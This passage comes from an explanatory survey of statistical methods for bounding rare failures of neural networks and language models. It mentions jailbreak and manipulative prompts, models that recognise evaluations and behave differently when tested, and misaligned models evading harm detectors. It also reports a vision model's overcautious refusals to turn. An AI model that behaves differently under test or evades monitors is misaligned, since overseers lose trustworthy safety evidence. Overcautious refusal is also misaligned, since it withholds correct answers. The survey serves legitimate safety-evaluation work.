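CountingProVe's limits allow a rough check of the cases that timed out. All six of RoMA's estimates fall within them, but the limits are wide. For ACAS Xu network 2.1, they are 0.45% and 5.01%. Direct sampling gives a more precise comparison. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) reports a violation rate of 0.75% from a million random inputs to the same network, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. RoMA's estimate was 0.82%. Direct sampling took 0.6 seconds and RoMA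 about 13 minutes, though on different computers.

### Agreement where failures are common

Exact Count confirmed violation rates from about 11% to 95%. At such rates, a tester can count failures in 10,000 random draws and estimate the rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, without fitting a curve. *RoMA* rejects direct sampling because rare failures require too many samples, but the comparison with Exact Count included no rare failures. Even at a violation rate of 10.6%, RoMA missed about one failure in eleven.

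Levy, Ashrov and Katz also applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, that had already been trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. They created up to 1,000 variants of each sentence by replacing words with similar ones. The scores were normally distributed for 81.6% of the 1,821 test sentences with the first version and 75.1% with the second. Average robustness was 97.18% for the first and 96.60% for the second, but there were no exact values to compare these with.

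Exact values were available for typing errors because a 100-letter sentence has only 2,500 possible single-letter typos. RoMA's estimates from 500 sentences, with 500 typos each, were 94.44% and 93.94%. Trying every typo in all 1,821 sentences gave 94.61% and 93.84%.

The estimate closely matches the exact count, although the scores failed the normality test even after the transformation. The match therefore doesn't support the assumption of normality. The typos caused errors in about 6% of cases, so a sample of this size contains thousands of failures and the shape of the far tail hardly matters.

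### The danger of extrapolating a fitted tail

On a normal curve, a rate of one in a million corresponds to a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the largest of 1,000 normal scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above it. RoMA would therefore have to rely on a part of the curve's tail where it has no data and the Anderson–Darling test cannot check the fit.

Suppose a network's scores follow a normal curve with one perturbation in a million above the threshold, except in a small region covering 0.01% of the ball, where the network is confidently wrong. A sample of 1,000 perturbations misses this region 90% of the time. When it does, RoMA fits its curve to the normal scores and reports a failure rate of about one in a million, but the true rate is about 100 times higher.

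From the same 1,000 draws, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. This bound is much weaker, but it is correct and does not depend on the shape of the scores. The formula needs three million draws to reach a bound of one in a million. RoMA appears to need fewer only because it assumes that the curve continues as fitted.

Sampling error would remain even if the normal model were exactly right. With 1,000 draws, a 95% interval around an estimate of one in a million would run from roughly 0.3 to 3 in a million. RoMA reports a single figure without an interval.

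Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region and falsely certify an unsafe system. They describe such regions as common in large networks, yet their proposal uses a limit of one in a billion. Without the normality assumption, gRoMA's Hoeffding bound would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ pictures to reach a margin that small at 99% confidence.

A more informative comparison seems feasible. Researchers could take one of the small networks and tighten the property until Exact Count, on a fine enough grid, finds a violation rate near one in a million. Comparing RoMA's estimate with that rate would show whether the fitted tail can be trusted, at least for that network.

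### Mapping safe regions without a curve

The 2024 paper by Marzari and colleagues takes a different approach to the cost of exact counting. Its method, ε-ProVe, looks for the safe parts of the input set and returns them as a list of boxes. It follows the same halving scheme as Exact Count but replaces the verifier with 3,500 random draws from each box. If all the draws satisfy the property, it marks the box as safe, and if all of them violate it, as unsafe. It halves any other box until it reaches a minimum size. (The ε in the name refers to that size and not to a perturbation.)

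The guarantee follows from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks, which here reduces to the zero-failure formula. If more than 0.5% of a box violates the property, the chance of drawing 3,500 inputs without a violation is below one in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the user can therefore be 99.9% confident that violations make up at most 0.5% of every box marked safe. The guarantee doesn't require any assumption about the distribution of scores.

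On the two-input network with an exact safe share of about 79.1%, ε-ProVe marked 78.5% of the input set as safe in 0.4 seconds. On ACAS Xu network 2.1, it took 27 seconds to mark 2,462 boxes as safe, covering 97.47% of the input set. Direct sampling had found 99.25% to be safe. The shortfall is mainly due to boxes that are still mixed at the minimum size, which ε-ProVe does not count as safe.

On another ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe marked the entire input set as safe, and a verifier confirmed that it contained no violations. The draws alone could not have ruled out violations. If 0.01% of the inputs had violated the property, 3,500 draws would still have contained none of them 70% of the time.

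## Bounds on rare harmful outputs of language models

An image classifier gives a picture the same label on every run, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

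The failure rate therefore depends on two distributions, one over prompts and one over the answers to each prompt. It also depends on how researchers identify harmful answers. The ACAS Xu properties could be checked by comparing numbers, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer is harmful, so researchers rely on a judge, which can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, another language model or a person.

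### Random prompts and random answers

Let q(x) be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to prompt x. The overall failure rate is the average of q(x) over the prompt distribution. A tester who draws a new prompt for every answer can bound this average with the same binomial formulas as before.

Reusing prompts invalidates the rule of three. Suppose that 1% of prompts always lead to a harmful answer and the rest never do. A tester collects 30 answers to each of 100 prompts. If none of the 3,000 answers is harmful, the rule seems to bound the rate of harmful answers at 0.1%. But the chance that none of the 100 prompts is among that 1% is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 3,000 different prompts, that chance would be less than one in a trillion.

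Sampling one answer per prompt, however, gives little information about any particular prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. They sent each request to each model first at temperature 0 and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

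| Model | One answer, temperature 0 | 10,000 answers, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For many requests, the probability q(x) of a harmful answer seems to be small but not zero. At a million requests a day, a probability of one in a million means about one harmful answer a day.

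### A certain lower bound from the tree of answers

Nazeri and colleagues fix the prompt and look for bounds on q(x). They arrange all possible answers in a tree. The root is the empty answer, and every node has one branch for each token that could come next. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁶⁴⁰ paths of 128 tokens, so nobody can search the whole tree.

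A lower bound on q(x) requires exploring only some of the model's possible answers. Suppose that the model begins its answer with "Sure" 1% of the time, and that 20% of those answers continue with harmful instructions. Harmful answers beginning with "Sure" then have a probability of 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2%. Suppose the search also finds a separate harmful branch with a probability of 0.05%. No answer belongs to both branches, so their probabilities add, and q(x) is at least 0.25%. The unexplored branches cannot lower the total, because no probability is negative. The bound involves no sampling error, so it needs no confidence level.

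Once the judge labels a partial answer harmful, the method counts every continuation of it as harmful. This is valid only if later text can never change the judge's verdict to harmless, which Nazeri and colleagues assume.

To find harmful branches quickly, the program compares the model's average internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt. The difference gives a direction associated with harmful text. The program then repeatedly extends the partial answer that best combines a high probability with activations in this direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful answers, so the lower bound is smaller but still correct.

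Seven experiments compared this search with ordinary sampling, allowing each method 1,000 generated tokens. The temperature ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, and each draw was restricted to the 10 or 20 most probable tokens. The ranges in the table cover these settings. In five experiments, sampling found no harmful answer at any setting, so its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval always started at zero.

| Model | Topic of the request | Upper limit from sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
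|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | explosives | 25–28% | 0 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | explosives | 3.8–5.2% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | network intrusion | 9.2–9.4% | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | robbery | 8.6–12% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | explosives | 6.3–8.6% | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the Phi-4 experiment, the typical sampling interval ran from 0 to 0.264. That upper limit corresponds to only 12 answers, because sampling was limited to 1,000 tokens and an answer could take up to 128. The tree search proved lower bounds between about 10⁻³⁴ and 10⁻¹⁴, except at temperature 0.2, where it found nothing. In one experiment, the search also found an unusual token after which the model answered harmfully. The token was unlikely but always among the ten most probable. A developer can use such findings to retrain the model.

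Sampling sometimes gave a better lower bound than the tree search. In two further experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, sampling did find harmful answers at high temperatures. For one setting at temperature 1.0, the Clopper–Pearson interval was 2.7% to 23.5%, while the tree search gave a proven lower bound of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The lower bound from sampling is nearly 50 trillion times higher, though it holds at 95% confidence rather than with certainty.

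### Why safety needs an upper bound

A proved lower bound above zero shows that a harmful answer is possible, but the true probability may be far higher, so the bound can't show that a model is safe. Suppose a billion people a day sent a prompt for which the proved bound is 10⁻¹⁴. If the true probability equaled the bound, the first harmful answer would take about 270 years on average. If the true probability were at the upper end of the sampling interval, about a quarter of answers would be harmful. In this method, the evidence for safety is still the upper limit from sampling, with its usual confidence level.

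A proof of an upper bound has to account for the harmless answers too. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this for very short answers. Their program also searches the tree, but it keeps three totals: the probability of complete answers that the judge has found harmful (H), the probability of those it has found harmless (S), and the unresolved remainder. At every moment

H ≤ q(x) ≤ 1 − S

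At each step, the program works on the most probable unresolved branch. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves every branch above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

The experiments covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks. In one task, the models continued provocative text by up to 32 tokens, and a classifier called Detoxify labelled the result as toxic or not. Each of the 300 prompts included instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. For Qwen3-4B, the proved lower and upper bounds on the probability of a toxic continuation averaged 9% and 32%. The program proved that this probability was at most 10% for 142 prompts and above 10% for 54, and proved neither for the other 104. For Qwen2.5-14B, it did not prove that the probability was at most 10% for any prompt. Checking one prompt took about two minutes.

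These proofs establish safety in a limited sense, but a tolerated failure rate of 10% is very high. To prove a much lower rate, the program would have to resolve nearly all of the probability. But each time it extends an answer, it sets aside the least likely tokens to save time, which can leave up to 1% unresolved.

Proving such a bound is much harder for longer answers. If a model chose each token from two equally likely options, every 128-token answer would have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. To prove that at most 1% of answers are harmful, a program would have to check at least 99% of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible answers. Upper bounds that hold with certainty therefore seem feasible only for short or highly predictable answers. Each bound also applies only to the decoding method it was computed for, here unrestricted sampling at temperature 1.

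### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

Most safety claims concern many prompts, so the tester must first state which prompts and how likely each one is. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this. The programmer describes the possible prompts as a graph, a set of items with links between related ones. A short program draws items from the graph at random, puts them into a text template, sends the resulting prompt to the model and passes the answer to a judge.

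One Lumos example certifies safety in conversations. It uses a graph of questions that invite harmful answers, with links between questions that have similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, moves along links to two others and asks all three in a single conversation. The test passes if the judge finds all three answers safe. Lumos correctly counts a whole conversation as one draw, because its answers depend on each other. After n conversations, it computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a safe conversation. The draws are independent only if the judge and other tools carry nothing over from one conversation to the next.

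Chaudhary and colleagues also tested two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, on scenes generated by a driving simulator. The table gives the 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

| Question | LLaVA, clear | LLaVA, heavy rain | Qwen2-VL, clear | Qwen2-VL, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | 89–96% | 50–62% | 78–88% | 3–10% |
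| Is it necessary to stop? | 19–30% | 58–71% | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Is a building in the way? | 58–73% | 48–63% | 76–88% | 81–91% |

(They report 200 draws per interval, but also an accuracy of 83.2% for one of them, which is not a whole number out of 200.)

The paper describes Qwen2-VL's answers about right turns in rain as unsafe with a probability of at least 90%. The correct answer to this question was always yes, so every error was a refusal to turn, and a model that said yes to everything would have scored 100%. In the paper's printed example, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor, which the paper itself calls more cautious than necessary. The interval is a valid bound on the probability of a wrong answer to this question, but not on the probability of dangerous driving.

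In another experiment, the researchers measured how often models revealed private email addresses when the prompt began with a random mixture of manipulative instructions. For each of 50 prompts, BEAVER computed guaranteed bounds on the probability that the model would keep the address private. Lumos then averaged these bounds and added a statistical margin for the choice of prompts. Over ten such tests, the intervals averaged 52% to 76% for Qwen-3 4B, which means at least a 24% chance of a leak. When the researchers instead generated one answer per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 94% to 99%. They attribute the difference to those settings, which make unlikely tokens rarer. A certificate for one decoding method can therefore be badly wrong for another.

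Wadhwa and colleagues combine proof and sampling in a similar way. They count the prompts for which BEAVER proves a harm probability above 10% and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of such prompts. On a comparable privacy task, they conclude at 95% confidence that at least 42% of the manipulative prompts are risky for every model they tested. As with certified accuracy, a proof supports each counted prompt, but the inference to new prompts is statistical. The interval also applies only to the prompt distribution that the programmer specified, which may differ from what users send.

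### Estimates of very small probabilities

Direct sampling needs about 30,000 harmless answers to bound a harm probability at 0.01%. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by sampling from a different model that gives harmful answers more often. They create it by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the original model's internal activations so that it refuses less. The method is importance sampling, and it corrects for the change by weighting each answer. If p(y) is the probability of answer y under the original model and r(y) its probability under the steered one, then

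q(x) = average of h(y) · p(y)/r(y) over answers y from the steered model

where h(y) is 1 if the judge finds y harmful and 0 otherwise. If the steered model produces an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, the answer gets a weight of 1/1,000.

On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 steered answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so it does not test the method on the smallest probabilities, although the paper reports some estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

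The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be far too low. Suppose that a model gives two kinds of harmful answer to a prompt:

- The first kind has a probability of one in a million, and steering raises it to 10%.
- The second has a probability of one in 10,000, but steering makes it rarer, at one in 100,000.

Among 1,000 steered answers, there is a 99% chance that the second kind never appears, and the estimate is then about one in a million, 100 times too low. In most of the remaining cases, one such answer appears with a weight of 10, and the estimate rises to about 1%. The estimate is correct on average, but a tester who runs the method once will almost certainly get the low figure and will be unable to detect the error from the sample.

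A guarantee would need a limit on the importance weights. Angell and colleagues can mix the original model into the steered one at each token. If the original model's share is one half, the weight for a single token is at most 2, but the weight for a 100-token output can reach 2¹⁰⁰, which is much too large for Hoeffding's inequality to give a useful bound.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which the answer is fixed and the prompt is random. Wu and Hilton estimate how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's top choice. They use tiny transformers with one, two or four layers, and prompts made of randomly chosen tokens, such as fragments of Python code. They ran each model on 4.3 billion prompts per distribution to measure the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between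 one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities from 65,536 runs.

They test two approaches. The first is importance sampling over prompts, which favours prompts that raise the target token's score. The second extrapolates from the model's internal activations, and it has two versions. The more elaborate version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the researchers count how many would produce the target token. The simpler version fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, much as RoMA does with confidence scores.

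Both approaches did better than direct sampling, and importance sampling did best. But Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know for a real rare event. Extrapolation has no guarantee because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Importance sampling is likely to fail when no one can find a prompt that triggers the behaviour, so Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation worth pursuing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tests a newer estimator, also based on activations, in the same setting.

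### Forecasts for new prompts

Small changes in wording can greatly change q(x). Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. For one request, they estimated that Qwen2.5-7B's harm probability was zero for the original wording but 14% for the most harmful paraphrase. The estimate of zero means only that no sampled answer was harmful.

A developer may therefore want to forecast the worst prompt among the many that users will send. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is

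1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of prompts exceed τ, a random sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their paraphrases and reliably predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because they split the paraphrases at random, so most prompts in the second group were rewordings of requests already in the first.

When a model has millions of users, the forecast depends on prompts too rare to appear in the test. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate beyond the test data. Under certain conditions, the upper tails of many distributions have nearly the same shape, so a statistician can fit that shape to the highest observed values and extend it. As Angell and colleagues explain, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this theory in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict the worst risk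 among future prompts. Estimating each prompt's harm probability by sampling would have taken too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed, handwritten harmful answer as a stand-in.

This forecast depends on at least three assumptions: that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, that the tail keeps the fitted shape, and that the stand-in rises and falls with the true harm probability. The third could fail if a model avoids the handwritten answer but gives the same information in other words. Better estimates of q(x), such as those from importance sampling, would address the third assumption but not the other two.

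### When the judge is wrong

All these methods measure how often the judge flags an answer, which may differ from how often the model causes harm. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If the true harm probability is q, the probability of a flag is

m = s · q + f · (1 − q)

A Clopper–Pearson interval computed from judged answers is a confidence interval for m. Judging more answers narrows the interval around m, even when m is far from q.

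If a judge misses some harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers must be higher. When the judge flags none of 3,000 independent answers, the 95% upper bound on the rate of flagged answers, m, is 0.1%. The rate of harmful answers, q, is at most m/s, where s is the fraction of harmful answers that the judge flags. If the judge catches only half of them, the upper bound on q is therefore 0.2%. If the judge never recognises a certain type of harm, its results can't bound the rate of that harm.

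Lower bounds have the opposite weakness, because false alarms can inflate them. In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues flagged any answer that contained a word from a short list. Some of the flagged answers warn that intrusion is illegal and then name a common network tool. The proof correctly bounds the probability that a listed word appears, but it is debatable whether such answers do any harm.

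Repeated sampling magnifies the effect of false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model that answers each request 10,000 times will appear to fail on about 63% of requests, which is close to the figure for Qwen2.5-7B in the first table. The judge in that study must have had a lower false-alarm rate on Olmo-3-7B's answers, because it flagged an answer for only 17.9% of requests. But confirming a false-alarm rate below 0.01% would require the judge to flag none of about 30,000 answers that people had checked and found harmless.

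Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, examines the related problem of comparing systems by their judge scores. He finds that tests on raw scores report differences that do not exist too often. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk is highest when judge and humans agree almost perfectly, so a high agreement score does not justify treating the judge as a human. He recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a smaller set of human labels to correct the judge's average:

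corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled answers

Suppose a judge flags 2% of 10,000 answers. People also label 500 of those answers and flag 1.4%, while the judge flags 2.2% of the same 500. Subtracting the 0.8-point difference from 2% gives a corrected rate of 1.2%. The confidence interval for that rate has to include the sampling error from both the full 10,000 answers and the 500 labelled by people.

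The correction works less well for very rare harm. If the judge agrees with people on all 500 labelled answers, the rate of disagreement across all answers could still be as high as 0.6%, by the rule of three, which is 60 times a tolerated failure rate of 0.01%. A tester could instead measure s directly on known harmful answers. If the judge catches all 59 of 59, s is at least 95% at 95% confidence, provided these answers are a random sample of the model's harmful answers. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection. A test on harmful answers from ordinary models would then overestimate s.

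## The objection that tests are convenience samples

A random-number generator can supply the random draws that the rule of three assumes when the inputs are artificial noise around one photograph. For prompts, patients or traffic scenes, nobody has a list of all future cases to draw from. The objection at full strength has four steps:

1. A confidence interval describes the population from which the tester drew the items at random, and no other.
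2. Most testers write their items by hand, collect them online or take them from older tests. They made no random draw, so their interval describes no population at all.
3. Testers who do draw at random usually draw from an archive or a list of their own making. Their interval covers that list, not the system's operational profile.
4. Adding items of the same kind narrows the interval without moving it closer to the true failure rate. A larger test makes people more confident in a wrong number.

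If all four steps hold, a bound of "at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence" is worthless as information about the system in use.

Shen (2026) found an extreme example in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and in the multiple-choice version Shen used, the correct answer always came first. A program that always picks the first option would get all 817 right, and the rule of three would bound its error rate at 0.4%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program would get 24.8% right. More questions from the same source would have made the bound lower but still false.

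### How designers choose test items

Language models are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with a scoring rule. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences and recorded how the designers had chosen the items and analysed the results.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Convenience sampling only | 12.3% |
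| Convenience sampling in part | another 27.0% |
| Deliberate selection within a defined range of tasks, at least in part | 55.2% |
| Selection by a stated rule, at least in part | 46.2% |
| Random sampling, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Random sampling only | 7.0% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The same paper's recommendations give the total for convenience sampling as 27.0%, so the total is either 39.3% or 27.0%. The percentages are also approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

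On these figures, most designers chose at least some items deliberately, so most benchmarks are not pure convenience samples. Deliberate selection can give much better coverage than taking whatever is at hand, but it does not give each item a known chance of inclusion, which the formula for the interval requires. About 83% of the benchmarks used no random sampling. The others sampled from a range of tasks that the designers had defined, and fewer than 10% of all the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

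Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics exam. Students take it without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore does not predict how it will do with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

Safety tests have the same problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures, typically without a confidence interval. The usual sets of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training, are also small. They contain 100 to 500 prompts, and some researchers use as few as 40, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). If 75 of 150 jailbreak prompts succeed, the 95% Clopper–Pearson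 interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues add that the true uncertainty about real-world robustness is probably much larger, since users' prompts need not come from the same distribution as the benchmark's.

### The error that more data cannot remove

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a formula for the error that selection causes. He applied it to opinion polls, but it holds for any sample from a finite population.

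Take a population of N prompts. Let G be 1 for each prompt on which the model fails and 0 for the rest, and let R be 1 for each prompt in the test and 0 for the rest. The test covers a share f = n/N of the population. The failure rate in the test is the population average of R·G divided by f, and subtracting the true failure rate leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). This gives

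test rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the test and causing a failure, and σ is the standard deviation of G, which equals √(p(1 − p)) for a true failure rate p. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the tester chose the prompts. But it requires correct records of which prompts caused failures, so it does not account for errors by the judge.

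Suppose a model fails on 100 of 10,000 prompts, and a tester picks 1,000 prompts that happen to include only two of the failures. The observed failure rate is 0.2%, and its one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.63%, below the true rate of 1%. With f = 0.1 and σ = 0.0995, the formula gives ρ ≈ −0.027, a correlation most researchers would dismiss as negligible.

Now suppose the population grows to a million prompts while f, p and ρ stay the same. The test contains 100,000 prompts and 200 failures, so the observed rate is again 0.2%. The upper bound falls to about 0.22%, although the true rate is still 1%.

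Random sampling avoids this because it keeps the correlation ρ close to zero, with a typical size of 1/√(N − 1). It shrinks as the population grows, at exactly the rate needed to cancel the effect of the population's size. Other ways of choosing items have no mechanism that does this.

Meng's best-known example is the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign together contained answers from up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose that half the voters supported Donald Trump and that his supporters were slightly less willing to answer, at a rate of 0.95% compared with 1.05% for everyone else. Then ρ is about −0.005, and

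error = −0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

The polls would put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%, an error of 2.5 points. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of the same size, so on this measure the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones. The usual formula would give a margin of error below 0.07 points for the 2.3 million answers.

Meng's example is hypothetical, but he chose the difference in response rates to match the correlation he had estimated from a large election study, which could be checked against the election result. If the difference were ten times smaller, the 2.3 million answers would be as accurate as a random sample of 40,000, still a 98% reduction in effective sample size.

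The same pattern appeared in 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) analysed a survey of 60,000 Americans matched to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. Among respondents whose votes the organisers could confirm, the correlation for Trump voters was still −0.0030. The 4,222 answers from Texas gave an estimate of Trump's vote share about as accurate as 19 random answers would have given.

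When failures are rare, even smaller correlations can invalidate the bound. If a model fails on 1% of a billion prompts, a random test of 3,000 prompts would contain about 30 failures. A selection correlation of −0.00017 would remove all of them. The tester would then find no failures and report an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

Nobody can estimate ρ from the test alone, because every item in it has R = 1. The formula therefore shows how much bias selection can cause, but not the amount in a given test. The bias can also go the other way, because safety testers often look for difficult prompts. This makes ρ positive and the measured failure rate higher than it would be in ordinary use.

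### Attackers and recognised tests

Some users of an AI system look for its weaknesses, so its operational profile (the mix of prompts it receives in use) can change in response to its failures. Suppose a jailbreak makes up one in ten million prompts in a month's traffic, from which a tester draws 3,000 at random. The test will almost certainly miss the jailbreak, and its bound on the failure rate for that month will be correct. If somebody then publishes the jailbreak, it may soon make up one in a thousand prompts.

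Benchmark prompts tend to be short English requests in a single message. Beyer and colleagues think this lack of variety helps explain why simple attacks work, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it into another language. An attacker who departs from the usual pattern is using prompts from outside the sampling frame. As with perturbed pictures, a low failure rate on random inputs gives little protection against someone who searches for inputs that cause failures.

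A second difficulty arises if a model can tell it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios in July 2026 that models were learning to tell when evaluators were testing them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). That is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but Needham and colleagues had reported in 2025 that language models often recognise evaluations.

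Recognition matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In the worst case, the model never fails on a test that it recognises. If it recognises a share r of the tests and its failure rate in use is q, the failure rate in testing is

m = (1 − r) · q

After 3,000 clean tests, m is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the model recognises 90% of tests, q can be as high as 1%. If it recognises all of them, the clean record gives no upper bound on q, however long it is. Selecting prompts at random does not solve this problem if the model can recognise the test from something else, such as its format or an artificial setting.

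### Thresholds moved from one question set to another

Shen also tested what happens when the population changes. Eleven small language models each answered multiple-choice questions and stated how confident they were. A system built on such a model lets the model answer when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes other questions to a person. Shen set a 20% limit on the share of the model's own answers that could be wrong.

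Shen used 200 calibration questions and a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound to certify a threshold. Picking the best of many thresholds after seeing the results would invalidate an ordinary bound, so Shen divided α by the number of candidates. Only three of the 22 cases (eleven models on two question sets) received a certificate. On fresh questions from the same set, the error rates in these three cases were 8.1%, 10.8% and 14.2%, all safely below the limit. With a stricter limit of 10%, no case received a certificate.

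Shen then took thresholds from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and applied them to TruthfulQA.

| Model | Certified threshold on ARC-Challenge | Error rate on TruthfulQA with the ARC threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | yes | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | no | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | no | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | no | 50.6% |

All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. But three of them had no certified threshold on ARC-Challenge, so Shen must have transferred ordinary thresholds for at least those three. The largest overshoots are therefore not failures of a certificate.

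But a certificate would not have prevented the problem. With its certified threshold, Qwen2.5-14B answered 99.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions. A system that let it answer every TruthfulQA question would have an error rate of 21.5%, again above the limit. Shen states that the certificate is void unless later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. The change of population was unusually severe here, since TruthfulQA uses questions written to attract wrong answers.

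### Items as draws from a wider population

Evan Miller (2024) replies to the second step of the objection by treating a benchmark's questions as draws from a larger, unseen population of questions that its designers could have included. On this view, the interval is meaningful because it estimates how much the score would change if the designers produced a new set of questions in the same way. Beyer and colleagues support his call for error bars on evaluation results.

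Treating a test's questions as a sample from a wider population of questions its designers might have written is a reasonable way to decide whether one model really did better than another or just got an easier selection. But it does not connect the designers' questions to the ones users ask. The wider population is also hypothetical, and its boundaries depend on the habits of a particular group of designers.

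*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these boundaries matter. It compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped by the concept each benchmark was supposed to measure, such as refusal or bias. If the safety benchmarks in one group sampled the same wide population, they should rank the models in a similar order, but the rankings often correlated only weakly. One test of social bias, BBQ-accuracy, produced rankings closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other tests of bias. Weak correlations make it risky to read a score on one benchmark as an estimate for "safety questions" in general. They do not prove that any single benchmark is bad, because two designers can have good reasons for defining a concept differently.

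Bowyer and colleagues (2025) correct another fault, the use of normal approximations with small samples. After 40 tests without a failure, the textbook interval has zero width, putting the failure rate at exactly 0%, while the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 7.2%. The correction is worth making because many safety tests are small, but it deals only with sampling error. For the 817 unshuffled TruthfulQA questions, the exact formula would have been just as misleading as the approximate one.

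### Random conversations from real users

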